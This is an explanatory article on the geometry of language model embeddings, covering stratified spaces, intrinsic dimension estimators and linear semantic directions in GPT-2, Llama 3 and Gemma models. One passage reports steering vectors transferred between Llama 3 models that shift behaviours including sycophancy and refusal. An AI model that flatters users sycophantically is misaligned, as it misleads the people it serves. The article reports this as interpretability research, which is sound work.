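# Low-dimensional semantic regions in language model embeddings and the evidence for a stratified geometry

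## Tokens, embeddings and the idea of a stratified space

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Each piece of text enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. An embedding with 768 numbers is a point in 768-dimensional space, so the embeddings of a model's vocabulary form a cloud of points. Words with related meanings may lie close together in it. The cloud may fill the space around it, lie along something much thinner, like a curved sheet, or consist of several parts of different dimensions that meet. Mathematicians call the last of these a stratified space, and since 2024 several groups have argued that language models contain one. Other researchers see flat subspaces or a single smooth surface in similar data, and some think that much of the structure comes from the measuring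 tools.

### From a prompt to a prediction

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards. Its smallest version has 124 million adjustable numbers. Anyone can inspect the model on a laptop, so it is a popular one to study. The course notes *Prediction to Generation* run the prompt "See you" through it.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, word fragments or symbols. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each common word has its own token, which usually includes the space before the word. The tokenizer splits rarer words into fragments, such as "all" and "igator" for "alligator". It turns "See you" into two tokens, which it passes on as the numbers 6214 and 345.

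Each number picks out one row of the embedding table, a learned matrix with a row for every token. In GPT-2 a row has 768 coordinates, as Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows. The table therefore holds about 38.6 million values, close to a third of the model's parameters. These values are fixed after training, so a token gets the same row whatever text it appears in.

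GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. (Many newer models bring position in later, inside the layers.) The sum is the token's first hidden state, and it passes through twelve layers, each of which computes a correction and adds it on:

h(next) = h + F(h)

The correction F has two parts, which *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes for non-specialists. In the attention step, the model compares a position with the ones before it and mixes in information from those that match best. In the feed-forward step, it transforms each position's vector separately. Attention doesn't use later positions, so the hidden state for "you" can include information from "See", but not the reverse.

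To get a prediction, the model takes the final hidden state h at the last position and scores every token t in the vocabulary with a dot product (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results):

s(t) = w(t) · h

Here w(t) is the row for t in an output table. GPT-2 reuses its embedding table as the output table, but the larger Llama 3 models learn a separate one (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*). The scores s(t) are called logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

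After the text "See you", GPT-2 assigns a probability of 8.5% to " soon" as the next token, 7.4% to " there" and 7.3% to " all". A program picks either the most probable token or one sampled according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

The margin is the gap between the two highest logits. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, so the margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities. For "See you", it is only about 0.14. Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* gives an extreme case, "To be or not to", where " be" gets 96% and the runner-up 0.4%, a margin of about 5.4. A small change to the hidden state could change the top prediction for "See you" but is unlikely to change the one for "To be or not to". The region for " soon" is the set of final hidden states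 that give that token the highest logit, and the margin is zero where two regions meet.

### Three things that go by the name of embedding

It is easy to slide between three sets of vectors here, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

The embedding table is a finite set with exactly one vector per token. Nothing in it depends on context.

Hidden states are far more numerous, because the model produces one for each token position after each layer in every text it processes. Even the state before the first layer differs from the table. In Calvin University's demonstration with GPT-2, the tokens that score highest against " Alice" in the table include " Wonderland" and " Ellen". After GPT-2 adds the position vector, both drop out of the top ten and unrelated tokens such as "wcsstore" appear. Context has more influence in deeper layers, though the original word's influence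 persists. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the share of a hidden state's nearest neighbours that come from the same word. This share stays close to 1 through the early and middle layers. By the last layers it falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied collections of words, which is still about a thousand times the share expected by chance.

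A whole-text embedding is a single vector that represents a sentence or a document. Software usually computes it by averaging a model's hidden states over the text or by keeping the hidden state at one position. Search engines compare these vectors to find similar documents. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) warn in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* against confusing the sequence embeddings that many programming interfaces return with the token embedding they study. A pattern among whole-text embeddings may show how a model separates reviews from news stories without showing anything about the neighbourhood of the token "you".

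### Length, angle and flat subspaces

The norm of a vector is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The Euclidean distance between two points is the norm of their difference. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their norms, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).

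The points (3, 4) and (6, 8) have norms 5 and 10 and lie 5 apart, but their cosine similarity is 1 because they lie on the same ray from the origin. Two tokens can therefore have a cosine similarity of 1 and still be far apart in Euclidean distance. The dot product, which the model uses to compute its logits, depends on both direction and length. The best matches for " aunt" in GPT-2's embedding table are sensible (" Aunt", " niece", " grandmother", " uncle"), but a long vector can also score higher than a better-aligned short one just because it is long.

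A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. A subspace of dimension k consists of all sums of multiples of k linearly independent vectors. GPT-2's embedding space has 768 coordinates, so it contains linear subspaces of every dimension up to 768.

### Manifolds, singular points and strata

*Unraveling the Localized Latents* (Li and Sarwate, 2025) gives the textbook definition of an n-dimensional manifold as a space in which every point has a neighbourhood that one can stretch onto ordinary n-dimensional space without tearing or gluing. The number n is the manifold's intrinsic dimension. A manifold may bend, so the space around it can have more dimensions than the manifold itself. The Earth's surface sits in three-dimensional space but has intrinsic dimension 2, because two numbers locate a town on it. A loop of string has intrinsic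 dimension 1 however it curls.

A singular point is a point where this description fails. One example is the point where the end of a wire is glued to the middle of a paper disc. The paper is two-dimensional and the wire is one-dimensional, and any neighbourhood of the glued point, however small, contains parts of both. Two crossing planes are singular along the line where they meet. Both planes have dimension 2, but the cross-section at the crossing is an X, which cannot be stretched into a line. A cusp is a curve that runs into a sharp tip and doubles back, like a thorn. It can be bent straight, so it meets the bare definition above, but it fails the stricter definition of a smooth manifold, which allows no sharp points. The smooth definition is the one that matters in most of this literature.

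All three pictures are stratified spaces. The formal definition builds a space in stages, from closed sets S(0) ⊂ S(1) ⊂ … ⊂ S(n), where the points added at stage i, if any, form a smooth manifold of dimension i. For the disc with the wire, S(0) holds the spot of glue and the wire's free end. The next stage adds the rest of the wire and the disc's rim, and the last adds the interior. These pieces are called strata. Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, use a simpler working definition, a union of manifolds that may differ in dimension and may cross. They call a point singular if it lies on more than one manifold and regular otherwise.

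The usual measure of how sharply a shape bends is its reach, the largest distance from the shape within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has reach 5, because its centre is the only point with more than one nearest point on the circle. A hairpin bend has a small reach. Two crossing planes have reach zero, because points arbitrarily close to the crossing lie equally far from both planes.

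If the wire is moved a metre away from the disc, the two objects still have different dimensions, but no singular point joins them and each is a manifold by itself. The formal definition of a stratified space includes this case, but only as a trivial one, because it lacks the interesting places where pieces meet. The difference also matters in practice. Martinez and colleagues note that one family of dimension estimators works on separate manifolds if the gaps are wide enough, but has trouble where pieces intersect. A finding that number tokens have a lower dimension than other tokens therefore doesn't show whether the two groups touch.

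Clusters are a weaker notion still, because a cluster is just a group of points with emptier space around it and can have any dimension. Towns form clusters on the Earth's surface, which is a single smooth manifold, and two swarms of bees form clusters that are fully three-dimensional. Clustering methods can also return as many groups as the user requests. Li and Sarwate set the number of strata to five in advance, so the five groups in their results are not evidence of how many pieces there are. Token regions need the same caution, because the output table divides the latent space into them whatever shape the hidden states have.

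### The manifold hypothesis and its appeal

The manifold hypothesis is that real data with many coordinates lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Photographs are the standard example. Nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, and recognizable images form a thin subset of all the arrangements. Turning the camera or dimming the light changes one image in this subset into another.

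The manifold hypothesis is appealing largely because it would explain how learning from limited data is possible. Suppose a learner needs one example in every cell of a grid with ten steps per coordinate. Two dimensions require 100 examples, five require 100,000, which is more than the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and 768 require 10^768. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. If the data vary in only a few directions, the number of examples needed depends on the number of those directions. This benefit doesn't strictly require a single smooth manifold. Martinez and colleagues prove learning rates for stratified spaces that depend on the dimensions and smoothness of the strata.

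Smoothness lets researchers use tangent directions, curvature and distances measured along the surface. Robinson and colleagues complain that many AI papers, perhaps most, take the hypothesis for granted, much as other fields assume a bell curve without looking at the data.

An embedding table is a finite list of points, 50,257 in this case, and any finite set of points has dimension zero. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) therefore treats the tokens as if they were a sample from a larger continuous space. But a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it can bend sharply enough, so data can count against the claim that the tokens lie on a smooth manifold only if the claim limits how sharply the manifold can bend. The argument repeatedly uses reach because it sets such a limit.

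### Four accounts of the shape

In the simplest account, which is linear, meanings correspond to directions and flat subspaces. Vector arithmetic on GPT-2's embedding table gives this some support, since subtracting "he" from "his" and adding "she" gives a vector whose best match is " her". Lee and colleagues add that tokens whose neighbourhoods can be described with fewer directions tend to have neighbours that share a meaning, as "police" does with "cops" and "Officers".

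In the second account, the space is stratified. Robinson, Dey and Sweet estimated the dimension around each token in GPT-2 and got a median of about 16 for tokens that contain digits and about 500 for the rest. They took this difference as a sign of strata. In 2025, Robinson, Dey and Chiang followed with a formal test, which rejected the hypothesis of a smooth manifold at some tokens in all four models they tried. Li and Sarwate proposed strata for vectors from the last layer.

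Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposes that each layer's hidden states lie on a single smooth, connected manifold, with an estimated dimension of only 1 to 3% of the number of coordinates. In this account, words divide a continuous space of meaning into coarse regions.

Some of the high estimates may come from flaws in the estimation methods. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traces the very high dimensions to a group of short vectors near the origin, which become the nearest neighbours of most other tokens and distort estimates that rely on near neighbours. For hidden states, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) gives a proof that true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, provided there is a limit to how much each layer stretches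 distances. Published estimates do rise, so by this argument they reflect something other than true dimension.

These accounts conflict less often than their titles suggest, because they are partly about different vectors. Mabrok accepts that the raw embedding table fails the manifold test and places the smooth manifold in the later layers, where context has reshaped the vectors. The table could therefore have strata while the later layers have a smooth surface. This can't explain the disagreement between Quemy and the two Robinson papers over the spread of dimensions, since all three measured GPT-2's embedding table.

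## How the dimension around a token is measured

Published dimension estimates for GPT-2's embedding table range from about 11 to about 500, and they come from different methods. Robinson and colleagues measured how quickly other tokens accumulate as the distance from a token grows. Quemy relied mainly on the distances to a token's closest neighbours, and Lee and colleagues counted the directions in which the neighbours spread out. All three methods would give the same number on a smooth manifold with unlimited, evenly spread points, but GPT-2's table is far from that ideal.

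### Counting directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Local PCA applies it to one small neighbourhood at a time, because a small enough patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat.

The researcher picks a token, takes its k nearest neighbours and computes their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ …, are the variances along the principal directions. The estimated dimension is the smallest number u of directions that covers a chosen share γ of the total variance:

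λ1 + … + λu > γ (λ1 + … + λD)

D is the number of coordinates. If the variances are 50, 30, 15, 3 and 2, and zero in every other direction, the first three directions account for 95% of the total variance, so the dimension at a 90% threshold is 3. It would be 2 at a 75% threshold and 4 at 97%.

*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) lists several other cut-offs, and three of them give different dimensions for this same neighbourhood. One keeps every eigenvalue above a fixed fraction of the largest, which gives 4 here if the fraction is 5%. Another keeps the eigenvalues above the average, which is 20 over the five here, and gives 2. A third cuts at a steep drop from one eigenvalue to the next. The steepest drop here comes after the third eigenvalue, which gives 3.

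The small variances at the end of the list may come from noise or curvature. A patch of eggshell is two-dimensional but slightly domed, so its points also vary a little in a third direction, and this variation grows with the width of the patch. On one curved test shape of dimension 6 in *Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* (2025), the local PCA estimates averaged 7.26. Most of the other methods gave estimates that were too low, some below 4.

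The number of neighbours also limits the dimension local PCA can return. Any k points fit into a flat subspace of k − 1 dimensions, so with 50 neighbours the estimate can't exceed 49, even if the true dimension is 500. Local PCA did very well in tests by Binnie and colleagues, but they attribute this mainly to being free to tune the cut-off against a known answer. The true dimension around a token is unknown, so the cut-off can't be tuned that way.

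### Ratios of neighbour distances

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the TwoNN method in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only two distances per point, r1 to the nearest neighbour and r2 to the second nearest.

The idea rests on how the volume of a ball depends on dimension. Suppose that points lie evenly at random in d dimensions, and that a token's second neighbour is at distance r2. The nearest neighbour could then be anywhere in the ball of radius r2 with equal chance. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r2/μ is μ^(−d). The ratio r2/r1 therefore has the cumulative distribution

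F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The method's main advantage is that its estimate doesn't depend on the density of points, as long as the density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the distance to the nearest neighbour, r1, is usually almost as large as the distance to the second, r2, and their ratio is close to 1.

It follows that log(r2/r1) averages 1/d, which gives the formula that Quemy uses for N tokens:

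d = N / Σ log(r2/r1)

If the second neighbour is 10% farther away than the first, the ratio of their distances is 1.1 and its natural logarithm is 0.0953. An average logarithm of 0.0953 gives a dimension of about 10, while the average logarithm for a ratio of 1.002 gives about 500. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives the form d = log 2 / log μ, where μ is the median ratio. With this form, a median of 1.1 gives a dimension of about 7.3.

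Facco and colleagues fitted a line instead of using the averaging formula. They sorted the ratios, plotted −log(1 − F) against log μ and took the slope of the best line through the origin, leaving out the largest tenth of the ratios. Leaving these out can change the slope a great deal. For 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional cloud with distant outliers, the slope was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth. Quemy keeps the large ratios, which lowers the estimates.

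A single token's ratio is too noisy to give a useful estimate of the dimension. If the true dimension is 10 everywhere, the distribution above implies that about one token in ten will give a value below 4.3 and another one in ten a value above 95. A plot of these values would show a long tail of high dimensions even though the true dimension was constant. Quemy therefore splits the table into cells of up to 800 tokens and pools the ratios in each.

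Another remedy is to use more neighbours. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed in 2004, picks the dimension that makes the distances to k neighbours most probable:

d = (k − 1) / [log(rk/r1) + log(rk/r2) + … + log(rk/r(k−1))]

If a token's five nearest neighbours are at distances 1.00, 1.05, 1.08, 1.12 and 1.15, the logarithms of the ratios of the largest distance to each of the other four add up to 0.32. The estimated dimension is then 4/0.32 = 12.5. Some researchers replace the numerator, k − 1, with k − 2 to remove a bias, which lowers the estimate to 9.4. According to Binnie and colleagues, the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about d/√(k − 3), which is 71% of the dimension with five neighbours and still 24% with twenty.

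The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged over tokens. If the estimates for two tokens are 10 and 90, their arithmetic mean is 50 and their harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is 18. Levina and Bickel used the arithmetic mean, but the harmonic mean is the maximum likelihood estimate if all tokens share one dimension and their individual estimates are independent. With two neighbours and the harmonic mean, MLE reduces to the TwoNN formula.

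TwoNN and MLE with few neighbours use only very short distances, where noise can hide the data's shape. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* with 5,000 points on a spiral in three-dimensional space. A single number fixed each point's place on the spiral, so the true dimension was 1. After they added a little random noise to all three coordinates, TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2.99.

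Their alternative, GRIDE, compares the distances to two neighbours farther out, usually the k-th and the 2k-th. The best-fitting d generally has no simple formula, so a computer searches for it. But d can be estimated roughly by hand, because under the distribution that Denti and colleagues derived, the ratio of the 2k-th distance to the k-th has a median of 2^(1/d) for any k. If the 40th neighbour is typically 7% farther away than the 20th, the dimension is log 2 / log 1.07, or about 10.

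Researchers run GRIDE for a range of k and check how the estimate changes. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) picks k from a range where the estimate levels off. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* instead averages the estimates from six settings, from the second neighbour against the first up to the 64th against the 32nd. More distant neighbours give a steadier estimate, but the density then has to be constant over a larger region.

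### Volume growth

The third method counts the tokens within distance r of a given token. In a flat space of dimension n, doubling the distance multiplies the count by 2^n. If 40 tokens lie within r and 1,280 lie within 2r, the count has grown by a factor of 32, or 2^5, so the dimension is 5. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the counts form a straight line whose slope is the dimension.

On a curved manifold the line bends. Robinson and colleagues use a standard approximation for small distances:

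log v = log K + n log r − Ric r² / (6(n + 2))

K is a constant that depends on how densely the tokens lie, and Ric is the scalar curvature, which measures how the volumes of small balls differ from those in flat space. The Earth's surface has positive curvature, so a circle of radius 5,000 km drawn on the ground encloses about 5% less area than a circle of the same radius on a plane. A saddle has negative curvature, so a circle drawn on it encloses more area than it would on a plane. The line therefore bends downwards for positive curvature and upwards for negative curvature.

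Robinson and colleagues first fit a straight line to get K and n, then compute the curvature from the residuals. They use only the middle of the curve, because small balls contain too few tokens and large ones may reach into other parts of the space. They acknowledge that the right range is sensitive to the particular curve. The curvature estimate also depends heavily on their assumption that tokens are spread roughly evenly. If tokens become sparser with distance, the curve bends downwards as it would on a sphere.

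*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (Curry, Lagasse and colleagues, 2025) calls the whole log-log curve at a point the point's volume growth transform. A flat stretch of the curve, or gap, is a range of distances with no new tokens. It may mean that the neighbourhood contains separate pieces. A sharp change of slope is called a knee.

### What a sheet and a wire look like

This example again uses the wire glued to a paper disc. The wire is long and upright, and the disc is large. The wire has 10 points per centimetre and the paper has 10 per square centimetre. The count starts from a point on the wire 1 cm above the paper.

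| Distance (cm) | Points within it | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | |
| 1 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 124 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 521 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2,069 | 2.0 |

Up to a radius of 1 cm, the ball contains only wire, and the slope is 1. At much larger radii it contains mostly paper, and the slope is close to 2. The curve has a knee between these ranges, where the slope reaches 2.6 even though neither the wire nor the paper has more than two dimensions. The count jumps there because a small increase in radius brings a large area of paper into the ball. A line fitted across a knee can therefore give a dimension higher than that of either piece.

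Balls of radius 1, 2, 4 and 8 cm centred on the spot of glue hold about 41, 146, 543 and 2,091 points. The slope stays between 1.8 and 1.95, so the one singular point in the middle of the disc looks like a slightly noisy piece of ordinary paper. The slope would fall towards 1 only at radii below about 0.3 cm, where the ball holds about six points.

In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon (2026) found the same thing in a simulated room with a winding corridor attached. For a point in the corridor, the slope was 1 until the ball reached the room, and then it rose. At the junction itself the slope was near 2, and they warn that dimension estimates can miss such points. The estimate is still correct under the definition given by Curry, Lagasse and colleagues, in which the local dimension at a point is the highest dimension among the strata that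 touch it, here 2. A token with an ordinary dimension may therefore still lie in an unusual place, such as a junction.

Curry and Speranzon therefore compare whole curves. They smooth the volume growth transform, take its derivative to get the slope at every distance, and group points whose slopes change in similar ways. In their tests on simple shapes, another method, HADES, located singular points more accurately. But HADES ran out of memory on a set of about 12,000 distinct vectors, even after they cut the coordinates from 256 to 100, while computing the derivative requires only simple line fits.

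A manifold can produce a knee where the slope falls, but Robinson and colleagues treat any knee as a clear sign that a space isn't a manifold. If a sheet of paper has some thickness, a very small ball inside it grows like a three-dimensional one and a larger ball grows like a two-dimensional one, so the slope drops from 3 to 2. Curry, Lagasse and colleagues count such a thickened sheet as a manifold with a boundary. A rising slope is harder to explain this way, although a single sheet that folds back close to itself would also produce one.

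A good fit to a stratified space doesn't prove much either. Curry, Lagasse and colleagues show that nearly any rising curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes can come from some stratified space, which they build by gluing half-balls of different dimensions end to end. They present the theorem as support for the method, but it also makes a fit to any particular curve weak evidence for the model.

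### Why the numbers are not comparable

The biggest problem is that the estimated dimension depends on scale. A hair looks one-dimensional from across the room and three-dimensional under a microscope, and both descriptions are fair. With neighbour-based methods, the researcher doesn't choose the scale directly, because it depends on the number of points. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2, the dimension of the plane. In larger samples, neighbours were closer together, so the noise had more effect on the distances between them and the estimate rose.

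In real embedding tables, the estimate can instead fall as the sample grows. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Quemy got a TwoNN dimension of 161 from random samples of 1,000 tokens and 14 from the full table of about 50,000. Using more neighbours also tends to lower the estimate, as *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) reports for both MLE and an extended TwoNN.

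A dimension estimated from volume growth depends on which part of the curve one fits. Curry, Lagasse and colleagues trained an agent to collect coins in a simple video game and examined about 4,500 of its internal vectors, one per screen image. When they fitted the counts between distances of 40 and 60, the dimensions ranged from 6 to 45, leaving aside points with too few neighbours. When they fitted the stretch from 50 to 90 neighbours for the same vectors, almost none had a dimension above 21. Quemy ran Robinson, Dey and Chiang's published test on GPT-2's embedding table and got a median dimension of 507 at short distances and 46 at long ones, while TwoNN gave 11 for the whole table.

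Local PCA can't give an estimate above k − 1, whereas estimates from neighbour ratios and volume growth can exceed even the number of coordinates. TwoNN's formula divides by zero when a token's two nearest neighbours are exactly the same distance away, so Quemy leaves out such ties.

Dimension estimates based on neighbour ratios are usually too low when the true dimension is high. Quemy checked this by applying the cell-by-cell version of TwoNN to artificial point clouds of known dimension in a 768-dimensional space. The test data left out the cluster of short vectors that complicates real embedding tables.

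| Planted dimension | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 14 |
| 40 | 28 |
| 80 | 45 |

The estimates rank point clouds correctly by dimension but understate the differences between them. An estimate of 45 could come from a cloud of dimension 80, and the estimates for clouds of dimension 40 and 80 differ by a factor of only 1.6. Quemy advises treating values above about 15 as instrument readings rather than dimensions.

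Part of the reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its edge. The outermost tenth of a ball's radius contains 41% of the volume in dimension 5 and more than 99.9% in dimension 80. Most points then lack neighbours on one side, which breaks the assumption that they are evenly surrounded. There are also far too few points to fill so many dimensions. Binnie and colleagues tested thirteen estimators on samples of up to 5,000 points and found that most performed poorly once the true dimension passed 6.

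A general correction factor wouldn't fix this, because how large the error is, and even whether the estimate is too high or too low, depends on the shape. Binnie and colleagues found that estimates were often too high on the curved spaces that describe rotations.

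## The case that meaning lies in low-dimensional subspaces and clusters

Simple linear operations work surprisingly well on language models. Adding a fixed vector to a hidden state can change a model's tone, and a flat boundary can separate texts about physics from texts about biology. Researchers who favour the linear account infer that models spread related meanings over a small number of shared directions, though "small" can mean three or several hundred, depending on the researcher.

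### Tokens with coherent neighbours

Lee and colleagues applied local PCA to the embedding table of GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 coordinates. They estimated each token's local dimension as the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. They then sampled tokens with different local dimensions and looked at their closest neighbours.

| Token | Dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
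|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54 |
| 450 | 531 | 550, 850, 460 |
| police | 577 | cops, Officers, NYPD |
| 2018 | 588 | 2019, 2017, 2020 |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| (random vector) | 605 ± 7.3 | ranch, aval, neighb |
| Pharma | 613 | Pharmaceutical, Drug, Doctors |
| Z | 616 | ze, zag, zipper |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip |

Neighbours share a meaning where the local dimension is low, but share only a few letters or nothing obvious where it is high. Numbers have the lowest dimensions, which agrees with Robinson and colleagues' estimates from volume growth.

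These dimensions are only modestly low, since even the lowest value in the table is half the number of coordinates. The most useful comparison is with 611, the dimension Lee and colleagues got when they ran their method on random points spread equally in all 1,024 directions. (With unlimited points the result would be 973, which is 95% of 1,024, but 1,200 neighbours are too few to show every direction equally.) The value for "56" is 17% below 611, while the value for "Nissan" is only 2% below it. The "Nissan" value is also within the normal spread for random vectors placed among the real tokens.

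Lee and colleagues say only the relative values matter, because the absolute ones depend on the settings. They tried 500 and 2,000 neighbours and variance thresholds of 80% and 90%, and saw the same trend. But they judged the coherence of the neighbours by eye, and the table has exceptions. "Pharma" has sensible neighbours despite a dimension above the random baseline. "But" has a dimension of 569, and its neighbours include "Yet" and "However" as well as the fragments "unden" and "challeng".

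GPT-2's vocabulary also contains far fewer than 1,200 car makers, so most of the neighbours behind the estimate for "Nissan" are unrelated to cars, and the estimate can't be the dimension of the car cluster. Interpreting the estimate as a cluster's dimension makes more sense for numbers, which have many more tokens.

The values seem to reflect something stable. Lee and colleagues computed them for the same 500 tokens in models of different sizes and found high correlations within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, though not within Gemma 2. They assume that models in a family share much of their training data, so some of the correlation could come from how often each token appears in that data. A token that rarely appears in training keeps a nearly random vector.

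Their most practical result concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to push it towards some behaviour. Lee and colleagues took 100,000 tokens and fitted a matrix A that turns each token's row in one model's output table into its row in another's. They then multiplied a steering vector v from the first model by A and added it inside the second:

h(next) = h + F(h) + αAv

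α sets the strength. Vectors from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters changed the 8-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice answers mostly as its own vectors did. The behaviours included sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. This makes sense because logits are dot products with the rows of the output table. If two models arrange those rows similarly, a direction that favours "wait" and "delay" in one has a counterpart in the other.

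The transfer shows that the models share a linear arrangement, but it gives little evidence about dimension, because A acts on the whole space. The transfer also depends on the output table. Lee and colleagues found that the output tables of the larger Llama 3 models match those of other models in the family, but their separate input tables don't.

### Directions between opposites

The claim that meaning has about three dimensions is older than language models. In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel. Ratings on different scales correlated strongly. For example, people tended to rate soft things as kind. Three underlying dimensions captured most of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

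Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in the embedding tables of three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated words, and kept 301 words and 28 scales. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", and averaged the directions from one to the other:

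d = average of (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the vectors of the two opposites. A word's score on the scale is its cosine similarity with d. These scores had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with the human ratings, depending on the scale. This is a success for such a crude method, since it was not fitted to the survey.

In a PCA of the 301 words' scores, the first three components account for 40 to 55% of the variance. If the 28 scales were unrelated and varied equally, any three components would account for about 11%. The first component is clearly evaluation, and the third is roughly activity. The second is what Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy" rather than potency, with "plain" and "slow" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other.

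This doesn't make the embedding table three-dimensional. The study describes only 28 scales, whose directions can span at most 28 dimensions of a space with more than a thousand. A word's position on the three components wouldn't distinguish "Tuesday" from "Wednesday". Even within the 28 scales, about half of the variance lies outside the three components.

Moving a word along these directions changes the models' answers. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word's vector along one scale by 35% of its length, restored the original length and tested the model on a different scale. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", then asked whether the model associated it more with "kind" or "cruel". The effect on the second scale grew with the cosine similarity between the two directions. In the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. Steering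 a model along one direction should therefore have predictable side effects on others.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the study with hidden states from the middle layers of two Llama 3 models, using 360 words and 32 scales. The correlations with human ratings were higher, above 0.8 for the best scales. Three components accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the words' scores.

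That figure depends partly on the choice of words, because a list full of kind, soft things would make the two scales look related. Kozlowski and Boutyline also ran PCA on the 32 direction vectors. Three components explained over 45% of the variance in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 9.4% if the directions were perpendicular and equally long. This baseline is a bit too low, because hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so differences between random pairs of words would probably share variance too. The agreement with human ratings is better evidence, since random pairs wouldn't reproduce which scales people treat as related.

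Steering had much weaker side effects in the larger model, but it also had much less effect on the intended scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is mainly harder to steer, so the weaker side effects may not mean that it keeps the scales more separate.

### Topics in hidden states

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied whole texts instead of words. They ran abstracts of scientific papers through 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The abstracts covered computer science, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics, and each topic had 14,560 to 20,000 of them. For each abstract, they kept the hidden state at the last token after every layer. Most abstracts end with a full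 stop, so the last token usually happens to be the same. This is useful because a token's identity strongly affects its hidden state.

The number of directions needed to cover 90% of the variance within a topic was small, often under 10% of the number of coordinates. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, 10% would be about 410 directions. The subspaces are therefore small relative to the whole space but have far more than three dimensions. The remaining directions also carry information. Saglam and colleagues looked at extreme cases along some of them and found vocabulary from subfields, such as condensed matter as opposed to particle physics. The Llama models compressed the abstracts most in the middle layers, whereas the GPT-2 and Gemma models did so in the early and final layers.

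They then tested whether a flat boundary can separate any two of the six topics, which makes 15 pairs. This means finding a vector w and a number b such that w · h + b is positive for every abstract on one topic and negative for every abstract on the other. Accuracy generally rose through the layers. The table shows the best layer for some of the models, which was always the last or close to it.

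| Model | Coordinates | Average accuracy | Perfectly separated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 96.68% | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 98.70% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 99.70% | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 100% | 15 |
| Mistral 24B | 5,120 | 100% | 15 |

Points are easier to separate when they have more coordinates, whatever the data mean. A flat boundary can usually separate even a random split if there are fewer than about twice as many points as coordinates, so Saglam and colleagues dropped economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each. The remaining pairs avoid this problem because even the smallest has 31,324 abstracts, about three times the 10,240 at which a random split would become hard to separate in the model with the most coordinates. Part of the improvement from GPT-2 to Mistral could still come from the added coordinates alone.

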